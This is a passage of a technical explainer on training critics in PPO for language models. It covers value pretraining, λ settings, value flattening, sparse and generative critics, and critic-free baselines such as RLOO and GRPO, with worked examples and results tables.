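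That claim is too strong, because the rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions for later states, which can carry the signal back. Once the critic has learned good values near the end, they enter the targets for somewhat earlier tokens, and so on toward the beginning. At λ = 0.95, a target extends about 20 tokens ahead on average. If each round of training moved the signal back that far, it would need about 50 rounds to cross 1,000 tokens and 400 to cross 8,000. The signal may move faster than this because a network generalizes between positions, but the network may also pass errors back with it. This delay is a real handicap for a run that lasts a few hundred steps.

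Setting λ to 1 for the critic solves the problem. Yuan and colleagues did this but kept a lower λ for the policy, where noisy advantages do more harm. Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), combines value pretraining with these separate λ settings.

With the policy's λ at 0.95, early tokens still get almost none of the final reward directly, and their credit comes from the critic's predictions at slightly later tokens. In VC-PPO, those predictions can be informative because the critic learned them from complete returns, so the reward reaches the early tokens through the critic's weights.

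### What the results isolate

The main comparisons limited the context, the prompt and response together, to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME, one attempt (%) | AIME, best of 32 attempts (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 |
| GRPO (no critic) | 35.8 | 63.0 | not reported |

With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on the AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. On GPQA, GRPO scored slightly higher, with 49.4% to VC-PPO's 48.8%. The ten-point lead on the AIME depends on how well the team tuned GRPO. The team cites a score of 47.0 from DeepSeek, which used GRPO on a base model of the same family and size but with different training data. VC-PPO's lead over that score is less than two points.

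The policy's λ had a clear effect while the critic's stayed at 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME, one attempt (%) | AIME, best of 32 attempts (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |

Yuan and colleagues recommend any value from 0.95 up to, but not including, 1. At 1, the estimate is unbiased, but its noise made the policy learn less from the same number of responses.

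This table also affects how the previous one should be read. The run "without separate λ" has exactly the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with a policy λ of 1, so it seems to be the same run, or at least the same setting, with λ at 1 for both networks. A reader would expect 0.95 for both, as in ordinary PPO. The full method's score of 41.9 likewise matches that of the run with a policy λ of 0.99, although the description of the experiment gives 0.95.

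If so, the jump from 5.6 to 29.4 combines two changes, a pretrained critic and a switch from λ = 0.95 to λ = 1. The second change alone removes the bias toward stopping, even with a bad critic. The further rise from 29.4 to 41.9 comes from lowering the policy's λ again, once the critic was good enough to make that safe. No row shows separate λ values for the policy and critic without pretraining, although the paper reports that removing either part hurts. The paper's best evidence for pretraining is therefore the comparison of 50 and 100 steps, and the plots in which responses stop collapsing. It is unknown how ordinary PPO would do with a pretrained critic and λ = 0.95 for both networks.

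### Whether any critic will do

Yuan and colleagues justify using separate values of λ by claiming that any value function leaves the policy gradient unbiased. But when λ is below 1, their equation still includes the critic's later predictions, so errors in those predictions can bias the gradient. An example with their rewards of 1 and −1 shows this.

Suppose the policy can open its solution with algebra or with geometry. Either way, it has 1,000 tokens to go and succeeds half the time, so both openings have a true value of 0. The critic predicts 0.2 throughout the algebra solutions and −0.2 throughout the geometry ones. At λ = 0.95, the algebra opening gets an advantage about 0.4 higher than the geometry opening, whether or not the answer is correct, because the outcome's weight is 5 × 10⁻²³. Every batch therefore pushes the policy toward algebra. At λ = 1, both openings get the same advantage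 on average.

The claim also conflicts with the rest of the paper. The team observed a badly started critic steering the policy toward short responses. If any value function left the policy gradient unbiased, such a critic could make training noisy but could not cause that shift. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), on critics that reason in text before they predict, similarly claims that value estimates act as a baseline and do not change the expected objective. That is true at λ = 1, but when λ is below 1 the critic has to be accurate to keep the gradient unbiased, which is why it is pretrained.

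### Warm-up since 2025

Later researchers have mostly adopted the practice. *VAPO* (2025), a follow-up to the ByteDance study, repeats the diagnosis and keeps both remedies. *EasyPPO* (2026) uses 30 critic-only steps as a standard setting for mathematics, search and programming tasks.

*T1* (2026) also measures what happens without a warm-up, using agents that carry out command-line tasks for a task-based reward, with λ at 1 for both networks. Its measure is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant guess. Without warm-up, the critic's score started at −33.6 and was negative at 30 of the 58 logged points, so for about half of the run, subtracting a constant would have served the policy better than subtracting the critic's predictions. A warmed-up critic's score stayed between 0.71 and 0.86.

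The experiments in *EVPO* (2026) come closest to showing that the critic's first predictions themselves do the harm. The researchers trained language models on two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, which supply their own rewards. One version first trained the critic alone for 200 steps. Another trained both networks from the start, but subtracted the batch average instead of the critic's predictions for the first 25 or 50 steps. Both versions beat plain PPO. The second gave the critic no extra training before the policy started to change, so its gain must come from keeping bad predictions out of the early updates.

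Sharing a network between the critic and the policy adds another danger. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains a model to use a search tool, with rewards for correct final answers, and puts the critic's output layer on the policy's network. Without warm-up, the untrained layer's errors changed features that the policy needed, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. OpenAI separated the two networks in 2020 to avoid this damage.

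A critic pretrained only on the starting policy's responses may fit that policy too closely. *Le Critique* (2026) proposes pretraining on responses from a variety of policies. *S3AC* (2026) tested this on reasoning tasks, using policies of different strengths, and the resulting critic made better predictions early in training than one pretrained on a single policy. The two pretraining sets also differed in size, so variety may not account for the whole difference. The single-policy critic later caught up by learning from new responses. Variety seems to help most before the critic has adapted, so it should matter more for a critic that never adapts.

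### Decoupled Value Policy Optimization

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) goes further by pretraining a critic and then keeping it frozen. The method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), uses preference data, unlike most of the work since 2025.

Their argument starts from the usual order of work in RLHF, in which a team trains a reward model on a fixed set of preferences and then trains a critic on the reward model's scores. The second step adds no new judgments, so whatever the critic learns about preferences must already be in the original data. The team could therefore train a value model on that data directly and skip the reward model.

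The value model, called a global value model, takes a prompt, a partial response and the next token as input, along with a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, which is meant to show what kind of policy it is evaluating. It trains on stored responses from many models. The target for each token is the model's own prediction at the next token, except at the last token, where the target is the response's score. During reinforcement learning, the model is frozen, and its estimates replace both the reward model's score and the critic's predictions.

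The main training data was UltraFeedback, a public collection in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. Simple labels of 1 for a preferred response and −1 for a rejected one worked about equally well. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, the win rates in percent were:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned by the team | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the team | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
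|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.4 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 12.6 |
| PPO | 13.5 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 19.4 |
| GRPO | 13.4 | 10.4 | 34.1 | 21.8 |
| DVPO | 15.1 | 11.8 | 39.2 | 24.7 |

DVPO scored highest in every column and on two other benchmarks, though it led PPO by only 0.1 points with the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The team reports 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time. A pretrained value model can guide a useful amount of preference training.

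The theory behind it is less convincing. In the paper's central lemma, a pretrained value model gives nearly the same policy gradient as a critic trained on the reward model's scores, provided that both are close to the true values for the current policy. Any two accurate estimates are close to each other, so the lemma does not show whether a frozen value model stays accurate as the policy changes.

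An ordinary critic does get new information about the policy during training. In the example of Australia's capital, the right prediction rose from −0.5 to 1.5 as the policy improved, although people's preferences and the reward model stayed the same. A critic frozen at the earlier stage would still predict −0.5.

With DVPO, such an error can do more than add noise, because no actual score corrects it. Suppose most of the models in the stored data fail when they attempt a long proof. The value model learns to assign a low value to starting one. If the policy later becomes good at long proofs, the frozen estimates will still discourage it from starting them.

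The sample of the policy's answers is meant to prevent this, because a new sample can change the estimates without changing the weights. But a few answers to unrelated questions are weak evidence of whether the policy can finish a particular proof. *V₀* (2026) tried to predict a changing policy's success from examples of its behavior and needed far more evidence. It used about 247 checkpoints for each model architecture and estimated each checkpoint's success from ten attempts per problem. Its model also predicts only from the prompt, before the response begins.

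Huang, Wang and colleagues found that their value model was better than PPO's critic at telling preferred responses from rejected ones (68.1% accuracy against 60.6% with the Llama model). This tests what a reward model does, whereas a critic has to predict how the current policy's own responses will turn out. They acknowledge that PPO's critic fits the responses its policy is likely to write. They list their method's fixed guidance as a limitation, say it may fail when conditions change a great deal, and suggest updating the value model from time to time.

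Their policies may not have moved far enough for the problem to appear, since reinforcement learning used only 10,000 prompts. It did appear in the mathematics experiments of Li and colleagues, which used a frozen critic as the only reward. When they used the critic's prediction directly as a continuous reward, the policy at first did better than ordinary PPO and then lost the gain. That critic was trained on checked answers, so the result may not carry over to preferences, but it is a reason to keep testing the policy against something other than the frozen critic.

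### Does length explain the disagreement?

Starting the critic as a copy of a reward model caused some early fluctuation in 2023 but made training collapse in 2025. Much of the difference is explained by responses having become far longer. At λ = 0.95, early tokens in a long response get almost none of the final reward directly, so the policy has to learn from the critic's predictions. The false credit for stopping early also grows with the number of tokens that would have followed. Shortening a response is also more likely to do harm in mathematics, where a solution is often worse without its checking steps, than in chat, where an answer may be no worse for losing a few sentences.

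Roit and colleagues needed a warm-up for 20-word summaries, so a bad start can do harm even when outputs are short. The harm seems to be greater and last longer with longer outputs.

The two studies also differed in other ways. The dialogue experiments built on a recipe with a KL penalty and normalized, clipped rewards, which keep the policy near its starting point while the critic learns. Yuan and colleagues used no KL penalty. The source of the reward was different too. A dialogue critic copied from a reward model starts with the right prediction at the last token, because the same reward model supplies the score. In the mathematics experiments, a program gave a reward of 1 or −1, so even the critic's final prediction could be on the wrong scale.

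Yuan and colleagues offer another explanation, that training can do more damage to a stronger starting policy. Their policy already wrote long chains of reasoning, and a few bad updates could make it stop.

The two kinds of failure change response length in opposite directions. When PPO failed in the 2023 dialogue experiments, responses became longer because the policy had found patterns that the reward model overrated. On a preference task, a reward model that gives long answers higher scores could hide a critic's tendency to shorten them, at least for a while.

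To separate length from these other causes, a team would have to vary length alone. It could do two training runs on writing tasks, one with responses of a few hundred tokens and the other with responses of several thousand. Both runs would use a learned reward model, a KL penalty and a critic copied from that reward model. Writing tasks suit this test better than mathematics problems, which need long responses. If length is the main cause, only the run with long responses should collapse at λ = 0.95, and setting λ to 1 should prevent the collapse.

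## What the critic gets wrong during training

A critic that starts out accurate can become less so during training, because the policy changes after every batch and the critic always learns from a slightly older policy's responses. Regardless of this lag, a critic may predict well which responses will succeed but miss the point at which a response goes wrong. Nearly all the measurements of this second error come from mathematics problems whose answers a program checked. The evidence on the lag includes a study of preference training, although a large reward model supplied the preferences instead of people.

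### Lag

The critic predictions that PPO uses for a batch reflect how well earlier policies did. Suppose the policy's chance of solving a typical problem rises by 0.005 with each batch, and each round of training removes a tenth of the critic's error. The error settles at 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05, where each round removes as much error as the policy's improvement adds. The predictions then stay 5 percentage points too low for as long as the policy keeps improving at that rate. If each round removed a fifth of the error, the error would settle at half that size.

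If the critic's predictions lag behind the policy's improvement by the same amount everywhere, they are uniformly too low, which favors stopping early when λ is below 1. Uneven improvement is worse, because the critic still predicts low reward for solutions that the policy has only just learned to finish, and the policy is wrongly penalized for starting them. A critic that is still being trained can correct this mistake, unlike a frozen one, but only if the policy keeps attempting those solutions.

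Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the critic's target abruptly by replacing the reward model partway through training. A reward model learns from the starting policy's responses and becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them. To correct for this, the researchers retrained it after every 100,000 responses on the same preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. The tasks were Reddit summaries and short chat answers, and the researchers used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of human labelers. At each switch they reset the critic and its optimizer because they considered the old predictions useless for the new scores.

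With a one-billion-parameter summarizer, the method raised the share of summaries that the 8-billion-parameter model rated above the reference summaries from 62.9% for ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. But retraining the reward model every 10,000 responses gave much worse results than retraining it every 100,000. In the three runs for which Ackermann and colleagues plot the critic's loss, it is high early on, especially during the first 20,000 responses, so a stage of 10,000 would end before the critic had settled. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that the policy learns from poor predictions during this early period.

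This is still a hypothesis, because shorter stages also change the reward model ten times as often, and each change replaces the KL penalty's reference model with the latest policy, which lets the policy drift further. In another run, the team reset the critic and its optimizer but left the reward model and the KL penalty alone. The win rate was 60.0%, compared with 59.6% for ordinary PPO. A reset seems harmless if the critic has time to recover, which is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. A run that reset the critic every 10,000 responses and changed nothing else would test it directly.

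### Three ways to check a critic

The value loss is hard to interpret because even a perfect critic has a loss above zero. The critic predicts the average outcome, and individual outcomes differ from it. With rewards of 0 and 1, a perfect critic has an average squared error of 0.25 for a state with a true value of 0.5, and 0.09 for a state with a true value of 0.9. The loss can therefore fall just because the policy has become more consistent, and a high loss on its own doesn't show that the critic is bad.

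Explained variance allows for how much the returns vary:

*explained variance = 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return)*

Suppose four responses have returns of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the critic predicts 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The errors are 0.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.10. The returns have a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.6. A critic that gave the same prediction for all four would have an explained variance of 0.

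Adding 0.3 to every prediction leaves the score at 0.6, because a constant error doesn't change the variance of the errors. A critic that lags by the same amount everywhere can therefore still score well, but comparing the average prediction with the average return reveals the lag. The best possible score also depends on the task. If the policy solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a critic that predicts these rates exactly scores 0.64.

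The most direct way to check the critic's predictions is to compare them with Monte Carlo value estimates. An engineer takes an unfinished response, has the current policy complete it many times, and averages the rewards. If each reward is 0 or 1 and the true value is 0.5, the typical error of this average is about 0.17 with nine continuations and 0.03 with 256. The method also works with a learned reward model, which then has to score every continuation.

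Sampling continuations takes so much computation that it is practical only for spot checks. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li and colleagues sampled 128 to 256 continuations at each of 19 points in each of 64 responses. This took at least 155,648 continuations, about 300 times the number of responses in one of their training batches.

### Right about the response, wrong about the step

A more serious problem with explained variance is that a critic can score well even if its predictions contain no information about what happens within a response. On the same mixture of easy and hard problems, a critic that recognizes the problem and then predicts the same value at every token, 0.9 for easy problems and 0.1 for hard ones, has an explained variance of 0.64. It also usually ranks successful responses above failed ones.

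Suppose the policy makes an algebra mistake on an easy problem, its true chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the response fails. With the flat critic and λ = 1, every token gets an advantage of −0.9, including later tokens where the policy was trying to correct the mistake. With an accurate critic, those later tokens would get only −0.2.

A flat critic predicts the same value at every token, so δ is zero at every token but the last. The last token gets the full −0.9, whatever that token is. At λ = 0.95, a mistake 100 tokens earlier is barely penalized.

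In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a critic of roughly this kind. They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, the competition-level MATH and the easier GSM8K, and used a program to check the final answers. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a well-trained critic.

In one test on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model's policy wrote five possible next steps from the same point, and the critic had to give its highest prediction to the step with the best average result over 256 continuations. The critic stayed near the 20% accuracy of random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. The five steps were probably often close to tied, since most steps barely change the chance of success. But near-ties cannot fully explain the critic's low accuracy, because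 averages of just nine continuations identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training.

A second test counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of the 256-continuation average. The critic's accuracy began low and rose to 65%, while averages of nine continuations scored 70–90%. An average of nine outcomes moves in steps of about 0.11, so it cannot be correct when the 256-continuation average is exactly 0.5. Its high accuracy must come largely from states that are almost certain to succeed or fail. Even among these, the critic often gave high predictions to likely failures and low ones to likely successes.

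The critic's error also grew toward the end of a solution, where prediction should be easier because less remains undecided. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic partly memorized early steps, which are similar across responses, and could not generalize to the more varied later ones. Predictions that stay near the middle would produce the same pattern, because the true value moves toward 0 or 1 as a solution nears its end.

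### Fresh continuations in place of a critic

A language model can resume from any partial response, so averaging the rewards of sampled continuations can replace the critic. VinePPO splits each response into reasoning steps and has the current policy write nine continuations from the start of each step. Their average reward is the value estimate for that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, plus any reward received. Every token in the step gets the same advantage. The policy does not train on the continuations.

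This is the one-step estimate (λ = 0), the setting most sensitive to errors in the next prediction when the critic is learned. Here the errors are sampling noise that averages to zero, so they do not bias the policy gradient. When the true value is 0.5 both before and after a step, the noise in the step's advantage has a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with 0.5 for a single outcome minus an accurate baseline.

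Kazemnejad and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned for PPO and changed only how they estimated the advantages. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models on both sets of problems, and the gap was wider on MATH. Removing the critic saved memory, but generating the continuations made each training step take up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one.

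VinePPO's steps took longer than PPO's, but it needed so many fewer that it reached PPO's best accuracy sooner. It took a ninth of the steps and a third of the time with the smaller model, and 36% of the steps and 66% of the time with the larger one. Raising the number of continuations from one to three and then to nine improved the smaller model's accuracy and shortened the time to reach a given accuracy, even though each step took longer.

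The number of tokens the policy has to write rises steeply with response length. A response with ten steps needs 90 continuations. If responses double in length and their steps stay the same size, there are twice as many starting points and each continuation is twice as long, so the policy has to write four times as many tokens. For solutions that run to thousands of tokens, this is a strong reason to look for a better critic instead.

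### Value flattening

The PPO runs in the VinePPO study came before the ByteDance work on value pretraining, so a poor start may account for some of the critic's mistakes. It can't account for what Li and colleagues found in September 2026, because their critic trained alone for 20 batches before the policy started to change. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models from the open Qwen3 family on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They set λ to 1 and used no KL penalty.

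In the 4-billion-parameter run, the Monte Carlo values often jumped between neighboring checkpoints in a solution, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. It appeared early and late in training, in both correct and incorrect responses. They chose their most striking examples for their jumps in Monte Carlo value, so those examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Their plot of all changes between neighboring checkpoints is better evidence, because the Monte Carlo changes are widely spread while the critic's cluster around zero. Sampling noise cannot explain the larger jumps, since with 256 continuations at each checkpoint the standard error of a difference is at most 0.044.

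Meanwhile, the team averaged the critic's predictions over each response and found that, as training went on, a correct response more often had a higher average than an incorrect one. Over the same period, the share of the variation in the critic's predictions that occurred within responses fell. Anyone watching only the first measure would have concluded that the critic was improving.

Li and colleagues tested whether flattening occurs outside language models by using FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They could compare the critic's prediction in each square with the actual chance of success from there. As they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother across the grid and less accurate.

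The FrozenLake test shows that flattening can happen without language, but it is less informative about the cause. When the settings are fixed, a larger grid may also mean fewer visits to each square and longer routes to the goal. A critic trained on too few visits to each square would also flatten the differences between squares.

### Does the loss flatten the predictions?

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. At λ = 1, with one reward R at the end, every token in a response has the same target. The loss for that response then splits exactly into two parts:

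*average of (V(sₜ) − R)² = (average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions*

Suppose a response has two states, the critic predicts 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the reward is 1. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, so the loss is their average, 0.34. The average prediction is 0.5, so the first part of the loss is 0.25, and the second part, the variance, is 0.09. If the critic predicted 0.5 at both states, the variance would be zero and the loss would drop to 0.25. Li and colleagues therefore describe the second part as an implicit penalty on variation in the predictions within a response.

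The identity is correct, but it concerns one response at a time, and the critic is trained to lower its loss over many. The identity therefore doesn't imply that training on it produces flat predictions. For example, a policy might solve a problem half the time. Its first step is equally likely to be good, which raises the chance of success to 0.8, or bad, which lowers it to 0.2. One critic predicts these true values and another predicts 0.5 everywhere.

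| Average over many responses | True values | 0.5 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the first step | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss after the first step | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Loss over both states | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| Part from the average prediction | 0.1825 | 0.25 |
| Part from the variance | 0.0225 | 0 |

Varying its predictions adds 0.0225 to the accurate critic's error, but its averages fit the outcomes better, which reduces the error by 0.0675. Over many responses, squared error is always lowest when the critic predicts the true value. The variance term comes from rewriting the ordinary squared error and is not an extra penalty, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, it cannot make flat predictions the best ones.

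Flattening must therefore have another cause that keeps the critic from reaching the minimum. The second factor Li and colleagues give is plausible. Neighboring states in a response share all but one of their tokens, so the network represents them almost identically and their updates point in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues measured this similarity and found that it declined as the distance between tokens grew. When a response succeeds, thousands of similar updates together raise the critic's predictions for it.

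The critic has much less to learn from than the number of targets suggests. Their batches held 512 responses of up to 8,192 tokens, or up to 4.2 million targets but only 512 outcomes. To learn that a particular step was a mistake, the critic has to compare responses that contain it with similar ones that don't. It can lower its loss much sooner by learning which problems are easy.

### Training the critic at three points

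Li and colleagues' remedy, sparse proximal policy optimization (SP³O), applies the critic's loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the method doesn't change the policy's loss or the targets.

They compared each critic with the Monte Carlo values for its own policy, after subtracting each response's average so that only changes within the response counted. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the new critic's mean squared error was 36% lower at the first point, 11% lower at the second and 21% lower at the third. The new critic also trains at these points, so the figures may overstate the improvement elsewhere. In plots for six selected problems, however, its predictions follow the Monte Carlo values more closely over the rest of the response.

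The policies improved as well:

| Average accuracy (%) | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with sparse critic training | Gain over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, seven mathematics tests | 17.95 | 37.60 | 45.57 | 7.97 |
| 4 billion, six general reasoning tests | 19.26 | 51.95 | 59.28 | 7.33 |
| 8 billion, seven mathematics tests | 23.58 | 48.50 | 50.51 | 2.01 |
| 8 billion, six general reasoning tests | 38.21 | 64.38 | 66.37 | 1.99 |

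All four averages are also higher than GRPO's. The gain is much smaller at 8 billion parameters, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, and by 0.7 points on ARC-C, a set of school science questions.

The explanation for the method does not fully account for its results. The loss splits the same way for three predictions as for thousands, so the variance term remains at the points where the critic trains. Choosing the three points at random scored 36.59% on the mathematics tests, slightly below ordinary PPO, while points at 20%, 50% and 80% scored 44.65%. Spacing alone does not seem to explain the difference, because random points would also usually lie far apart and their updates would overlap little. Fixed positions, or reliable coverage of the later part of a response, seem to matter too.

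The experiments that varied the number of points give the redundancy explanation more support. Training rewards were highest with three, four or eight points and fell toward those of ordinary PPO with 16 or 64. Even 64 points are more than 100 tokens apart in a response of 8,192 tokens, so if overlapping updates are the cause, the overlap must extend well beyond neighboring words.

The extra point at 95% also cut the 4-billion-parameter model's repetition rate from 18.33% to 1.12%. Without that point, the model still scored 44.10% on mathematics, far above PPO, so a team that tries sparse training should check the ends of long responses as well as the accuracy.

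A better critic helped a lot at λ = 1, even though its errors do not bias the first update on a batch at that setting. Li and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle and point to noise in finite batches and to later updates, in which a wrong advantage can change what PPO clips. Their runs made only two policy updates per batch, so most of the benefit probably came from less noise. At λ = 0.95, flat predictions would also assign blame to the wrong tokens, so correcting them might help more, but these experiments did not test that.

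### A critic that reasons before it predicts

*Bringing Value Models Back* argues instead that the usual critic does too little computation for its task. It reads a partial response and estimates its value in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Predicting whether a half-finished solution will work may require doing much of the remaining algebra, which is hard to do in one pass.

The formal version of this argument comes from complexity theory. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers computations of fixed depth. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time. They widely believe that problems this hard lie outside TC⁰, which would mean that a single pass can't solve them, although a transformer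 that writes out intermediate steps can. These are worst cases, so they don't show that a single pass is unable to compute the chance of solving a typical mathematics problem.

If the argument is right, a larger critic should not help much. To test this, the researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter policy, so that the critics could not lag behind it, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems with checked answers. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds. The critics' errors, measured against Monte Carlo values, were similar at every size but varied widely between seeds. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger critics gave better policies, although that study measured the trained policy and not the critic's error.

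One alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the partial solution and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which is converted to a prediction between 0 and 1. Its prompt includes the policy's size and a running average of the policy's recent rewards. The running average addresses the critic's lag behind the policy, because it changes as the policy improves, even before the critic's weights change.

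The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewards it with 1 − (outcome − prediction)², first while the policy is frozen and later while the policy is also training. Reinforcement learning matters more for accuracy than imitation does. It cut the critic's mean squared error from 0.137 after imitation to 0.051, while GPT-5 itself, given the same prompt, had an error of 0.129. Being able to judge a solution is not enough to predict accurately how often this particular policy would finish it correctly.

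On problems like those in training, the generative critic's error was 20% lower than that of a one-pass critic. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the competition used in the ByteDance experiments, it was 52% lower. It was also better at picking the best of several next steps:

| Possible next steps | Random choice | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
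| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Even with value pretraining, the one-pass critic was only modestly better than chance at choosing between two steps, which agrees with the 2024 VinePPO result. The generative critic was clearly better but still chose the wrong step more than a quarter of the time.

The generative critic improved the policy only slightly. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 51.9% with the generative critic and 50.4% with VC-PPO, which pretrains a one-pass critic. Each iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as an iteration of ordinary PPO. The researchers argue that the extra computation is worthwhile because the policy learns from fewer responses and keeps improving after VC-PPO levels off. For a team with limited computation, 1.5 points is a modest gain for twice the computation per iteration,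 and running PPO for longer is a fair alternative until it stops improving.

A one-pass critic may also deteriorate as the policy moves away from its starting point. The evidence for this is the larger error gap on unfamiliar problems, which is only indirect because the test changes the problems and keeps the policy fixed.

The two diagnoses could both be right, and the experiments do not yet separate them. The one-pass critics in this study trained at every token, which Li and colleagues blame for flattening. The generative critic worked with whole segments of a response, so it trained on fewer states that were further apart. Some of its advantage may come from that rather than from its reasoning. But Li and colleagues reduced the error of a one-pass critic without giving it more computing power, so limited power cannot explain all of the error in the ordinary one. Training a one-pass critic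 at a few points per response, on the same frozen policy, would show how much error is left for reasoning to reduce.

### From symptom to remedy

Different faults can produce similar training curves, so it helps to run a check before choosing a remedy. Most of the remedies below come from tasks with programmatically checked rewards, though critic-only training also stabilized preference-based runs in 2023. The advice on replacing a reward model comes from work by Ackermann and colleagues with simulated preferences.

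| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards rise, but predictions on new responses stay too low | Lag | Compare average prediction and average return before the critic trains on the batch | Train the critic faster; raise λ |
| Progress stalls after a new reward model arrives | The critic has not learned the new scores | Plot value loss from the moment of the switch | Train the critic alone first; change the reward model less often |
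| Explained variance is below zero | Predictions are worse than a constant | Measure it on responses the critic has not trained on | Use the batch average as the baseline while the critic trains |
| Responses become shorter and less accurate | Predictions are too low and λ is below 1 | Plot predictions against token position | Value pretraining; λ = 1 for the critic |
| Explained variance is high, but predictions barely change within a response | Value flattening | Compute Monte Carlo values at several points in a few responses | Train the critic at a few separated points, including one near the end |
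| The critic cannot pick the better of two next steps | Flattening, or too little computation per prediction | Compute Monte Carlo values for each step | Sparse training first; then fresh continuations for short responses, or a generative critic |
| Reward rises while people like the responses less | An error in the reward model, not the critic | Collect new human comparisons | Retrain or replace the reward model |

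## Replacing the critic with several responses per prompt

A team can avoid the work of fixing a poor critic by not training one and instead using the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. Methods of this kind beat PPO in a 2024 comparison on human preferences. Most open-source projects stopped using critics after DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO, one of these methods. Several groups have since reported better results with a critic, mostly on long solutions whose answers a program checked.

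### The leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, treats a whole response as one action. It multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a 2019 extension of it, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), to RLHF. The policy writes k responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

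*Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)*

Rᵢ is the reward of response i, including the KL penalty for the whole response. Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For a response with reward 1, the other three rewards average 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For a response with reward 0, the others average 2/3, so its advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

Leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline independent of the tokens in that response, so by the baseline proof the average update stays the same. Unlike a critic, the baseline also can't lag behind the policy, because the current policy generated all the responses. But it is noisy. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of one half, an average of three rewards is typically off by 0.29 from the true value, and an average of fifteen by 0.13.

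### Group normalization in GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each reward with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

*Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)*

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective, so it keeps PPO's limit on updates and drops only the critic.

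Including a response's own reward in the mean does little harm, because it shrinks every advantage to (k − 1)/k of its RLOO value, here from 2/3 to 1/2, without changing the direction of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

| Rewards in the group | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
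| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67, 0.67 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
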